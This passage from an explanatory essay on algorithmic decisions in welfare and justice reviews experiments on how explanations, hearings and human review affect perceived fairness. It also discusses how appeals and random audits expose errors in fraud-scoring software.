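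A proper test would need a welfare agency willing to assign its local offices at random to three groups. The first group would use software that the agency designed alone. In the second, the agency would ask claimants for their views at the start of the design. In the third, claimants' representatives would decide jointly with the agency what the software is for and how many honest people it may flag. Researchers would survey claimants before and after the software was introduced, leaving out anyone who had helped to design it, and ask separately about the software, the agency and the fairness of the process. They would also audit the software's errors to find out whether any rise in trust was deserved.

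Within every office, the agency would tell half the claimants, again at random, how it had designed the software. If joint design raised trust only among claimants who were told about it, the announcement would be the cause. If it also raised trust among claimants who were not told, the software was probably treating people better. To allow for outcome favourability, the survey would have to record whether the software had flagged each claimant.

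The cost is probably one reason why nobody has done this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in trust of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would normally need about 390 people in each group. But claimants at the same office have the same staff and the same queues, so their answers resemble one another, and each extra person adds less information. With 50 claimants per office and a modest correlation of 0.02 between their answers, the number needed grows by a factor of

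1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98.

That makes about 780 claimants, or 16 offices, in each of the three groups, and 48 offices in total. Detecting a rise of only 0.1 standard deviations, which may be more realistic for people who just read a paragraph in a letter, would take four times as many. Each office with joint design would also need its own panel and possibly its own version of the software. If they all shared one version, the study would test only one design, and one good or bad panel could decide the result.

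Parts of this are clearly feasible. Researchers in the Netherlands have compared social assistance recipients on the usual scheme with others randomly assigned to schemes with fewer conditions, and found that trust in local government rose in the second group. Other researchers have randomly varied whether an algorithm or a human employer hired more than 1,500 American workers for paid tasks, and tracked the workers' attitudes to AI over three surveys.

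A cheaper first step would be to repeat the German experiment with claimants, adding the number of honest people flagged and a question about trust in the agency. It would still measure reactions to a line in a description, but it would show whether claimants, who might be flagged themselves, also see little difference between asking for an opinion and asking for consent.

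## Can reasons, appeals or human review make up for having had no say?

Few agencies let claimants help design their software. More often, they give reasons for a decision, hear the person's side, accept appeals or have an official check the software's recommendations. These measures can reach everyone the system decides about, while a design panel has room for only a few people. But they come after someone else has settled what the system is for and how many mistakes it may make. Researchers have tested them in several large experiments, mostly by asking people how fair they think a procedure is.

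### What a reason is worth

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed official letters to 4,250 Germans, who matched the population in age, gender and education. The letters concerned an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother who had applied for a daycare place, and a graduate who had applied for a master's course. About half of the participants read letters signed by an official, and the others read unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

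The researchers also varied the reasons given in the letters. In the daycare case, the shortest letter contained only the refusal. Another added that the authority allocates places under the applicable regulations, which the mother could have taken for granted. A third listed general criteria, such as the capacity of the centres she had chosen. The last two listed the criteria and applied them to her. One said that her chosen centres had no free place, and the other said that she could have got a place if she had considered centres further away.

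Participants rated how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated, each from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each reason raised that average across the three cases, compared with a refusal that gave no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Official decided | Software decided |
|---|---|---|
| Empty formula about regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
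| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Why this person was refused | +0.82 | +1.22 |

When no reason was given, people rated the automated decision 0.58 points less fair than the official's. An individual reason raised the software's rating by 1.22 points and the official's by 0.82, which narrowed the gap to about 0.18 points. The gap almost vanished in the university case, but about a quarter of a point remained in the daycare case. These results suggest that reasons improve perceived fairness most for automated decisions, yet German law lets agencies omit them for some of those decisions.

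The empty formula also raised the ratings, although it gave the applicant no information. It raised them about a quarter as much as an individual reason did for the software, and nearly half as much for the official. In the university case, participants thought an official's letter with the formula was as fair as one with an individual reason. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 717 people used a mock version of software that the Dutch police use to give advice. Any explanation raised their trust and made them more likely to follow the advice.

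Henning and Langenbach chose cases in which clear criteria led directly to the result. A fraud score built from several dozen indicators is harder to explain in one sentence. The EU's AI Act provides for a right to a "meaningful explanation" of the AI system's part in some decisions, but Henning and Langenbach point out that it does not specify the form of the explanation.

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared how trust was affected by explanation and by access, meaning whether the algorithm is open to inspection, in two cases: a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation raised trust more than access did, and some of the gain was in trust in the official as well as the algorithm, but the effects differed between the cases. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in China in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*.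 Explanation again raised trust, but access also affected it, so the replication database FORRT records the outcome as mixed.

### A hearing before a machine

A hearing gives people a voice in their own case, as in Thibaut and Walker's mock disputes. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether a hearing still helps when the judge is an algorithm. The researchers told 1,710 Americans about John Smith, who in different versions wants a refund for a camera, asks for bail on a drugs charge or awaits sentence for manslaughter, and always loses. They varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and how easy the reasoning was to follow. The easier version set out the reasoning as a flowchart. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

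A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case. Participants rated the procedure 0.58 points less fair on a seven-point scale when an algorithm decided than when a human judge did. A hearing raised the rating by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning by 0.30. The researchers found no clear evidence that either raised it more for a human judge than for an algorithm. The two gains together are about as large as the gap between algorithm and judge, so an algorithm that offered both would seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither, but less fair than one who offered both.

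Chen and colleagues estimate that only 2% of the gap between the human judge and the algorithm came from beliefs about whether John felt he could make his arguments, compared with 29% from beliefs about the judge's accuracy and 27% from beliefs about whether the judge had considered all the facts. These estimates rest on strong assumptions, since someone who thinks a procedure is unfair may assume it is inaccurate too. Participants had read that both the judge and the algorithm were highly accurate, but could not check this.

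### How much the official has to do

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 American workers on Mechanical Turk about police searches for weapons, school admissions and where officials send refugees. Participants did not learn how any case ended, so a favourable result could not influence them. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

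| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official who always does a separate analysis as well as using the algorithm | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People liked thorough review best, and the researchers' analysis suggests this was partly because they expected it to be more accurate. But they rated an official who usually relied on the algorithm about as fair as one who worked without it. An agency could therefore automate most of the work and be rated about as fair, as long as an official could still intervene.

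The official's reputation matters too. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives separate scores for the police case: 4.51 for an officer working alone and 4.50 for the algorithm. The researchers suggest that police violence, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced trust in officers. If so, an official's signature will help an agency least when people already distrust it.

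In a later study of court decisions, people paid even less attention to how carefully the human reviewer worked. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants. Having a judge review an algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, closed the gap in perceived fairness with a purely human court. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

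*AI in the Public Eye* reports an experiment on needs assessments in child welfare, in which 932 Finnish civil servants thought automated decisions considerably more legitimate when the agency disclosed the algorithm and when a human took part. The researchers planned to repeat the experiment with citizens in 2024 and expected them to be more reluctant to leave decisions to an algorithm. Parents whose children the agency assesses may want something other than disclosure and human involvement.

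### A better rating for the same mistakes

These experiments measured how reasons, hearings or review affect people's opinions of a system. None of them compared an accurate system with an inaccurate one, and people's opinions can improve while the system keeps making the same mistakes.

In the earlier example, fraud software flags 610 of 10,000 claimants, 490 of them honest. If an official opens every flagged file and approves every flag, the agency can truthfully say that a human makes each decision, and people will probably think the procedure fairer, but 490 honest people still face an accusation. If a more careful official clears 80% of the honest claimants and mistakenly clears 10% of the 120 fraudsters, 98 honest people and 108 fraudsters remain. The share of suspects who are innocent falls from about 80% to under half. The careful review spares 392 honest people an accusation, but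 the public may hardly notice the difference between the two officials.

Human review can also fail when officials take it seriously. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, found that officials trusted an AI system's advice when it matched their own judgment, so an official who shares the software's prejudice is unlikely to correct it. *Will Algorithms Blind People* (2020) describes an experiment in which even experienced decision-makers missed some of an algorithm's mistakes, although they could see explanations of its advice. Michigan's officials likewise let through many false fraud findings.

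*Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) shows that an official can also turn fair recommendations into unfair decisions by following them more often for one group than for another. Suppose software wrongly flags 50 of every 1,000 honest men and 50 of every 1,000 honest women. If the official overrules 40 of the flags against men but only 10 of those against women, 10 men and 40 women will be investigated. Honest women are then four times as likely as honest men to be wrongly investigated, even though the software passes the test for equal error rates. Studies have found mixed results on whether officials and algorithms do better together, so an agency has to test the two together.

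*Better Together* explains that human oversight under the AI Act is mainly meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An official who approves everything may reassure the public but does nothing to reduce those risks.

But people's distrust of software can be as undeserved as their trust. The workers on Mechanical Turk thought an algorithm alone was about as accurate as an official alone, but less fair. Bonezzi (2022) reports experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, although a judge or a recruiter can be just as hard to understand. If a system is good, clear reasons may only correct a prejudice against it. However, an agency can't tell from the ratings whether it has corrected a prejudice or hidden a fault, so it has to count the system's mistakes.

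An appeal route made no significant difference in the British study of benefit claimants, which did vary the error rate. Researchers could test whether reasons and review help a good system more than a bad one by giving some participants a system that makes few mistakes and others one that makes many, and adding the same reasons to both. If the ratings rose equally, an agency could gain as much credit by adding reasons to a bad system as to a good one.

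### What brings mistakes to light

A reason helps a person find a mistake if it includes a fact she can check. If the woman in the earlier example had received a Robodebt letter stating that she owed A$5,850 because she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, she would have known at once that the earnings figure was false. A letter that cited only the regulations might have made the demand seem fairer, but it would have given her nothing to dispute. The mother in the daycare experiment can't easily check whether the centres were full. An Arkansas care recipient could have spotted that the software didn't count her diabetes only if the letter had listed the conditions included in the assessment.

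An agency can also choose a convenient reason, because several different changes could usually have lowered a score. Some foreign parents in the Netherlands might have escaped a check if they had been Dutch, or if they had claimed fewer hours of childcare. An agency could have hidden the discrimination by giving only the second reason, which would have sounded like helpful advice. Henning and Langenbach note that a truthful explanation of what would have changed the result can reveal a criterion the law forbids, which gives an agency a motive to pick another. Claimants would be safer if they could change any fact in their own file and see how their score changed.

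Appeals uncover only the mistakes that people contest. If a tenth of the 490 honest claimants appeal and 90% of them win, the agency will correct 44 mistakes and leave 446. The agency could then point out that only 8% of the people it flagged had appealed. Successful appeals may change nothing for anyone else, as happened with Robodebt. Appeals help to fix a faulty rule only if somebody counts the reversals, looks for a pattern and has the power to stop the software.

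A random check can show that the software has a serious problem without anyone having to complain, design a better letter or wait for an appeal. Suppose experienced caseworkers re-examine 50 of the 610 flagged files, chosen at random and mixed with unflagged ones so they can't tell which is which. They should find about 40 honest people among the 50 flagged. Chance could move the estimated share of honest people by about 11 percentage points either way, but even the lowest plausible figure, 69%, would show that most of the flags were wrong. The caseworkers would still have to judge the files correctly, and they could miss mistakes in the records themselves.

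Access to the algorithm had less effect on trust than explanation did in Grimmelikhuijsen's experiment, but it may do more to uncover mistakes. Most claimants will never read a published rule, and the Germans in the burglary study did not give higher ratings when experts had tested the system. But an expert such as Whiteford, who suspected Robodebt's averaging, can find a fault that affects everyone by reading the rule once. An agency that chose its safeguards by their effect on trust ratings might write friendlier letters and keep the algorithm secret.

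An honest explanation and a careful review cannot help much when the rule itself is unjust. The Dutch mother who had to repay €10,800 over a missing €200 might have received an accurate explanation of her debt. An official who checked her file would have found no mistake under the all-or-nothing rule, and until October 2019 she would probably have lost an appeal in the end. Changing her debt required changing the rule, which the people who had to repay money had no part in writing.
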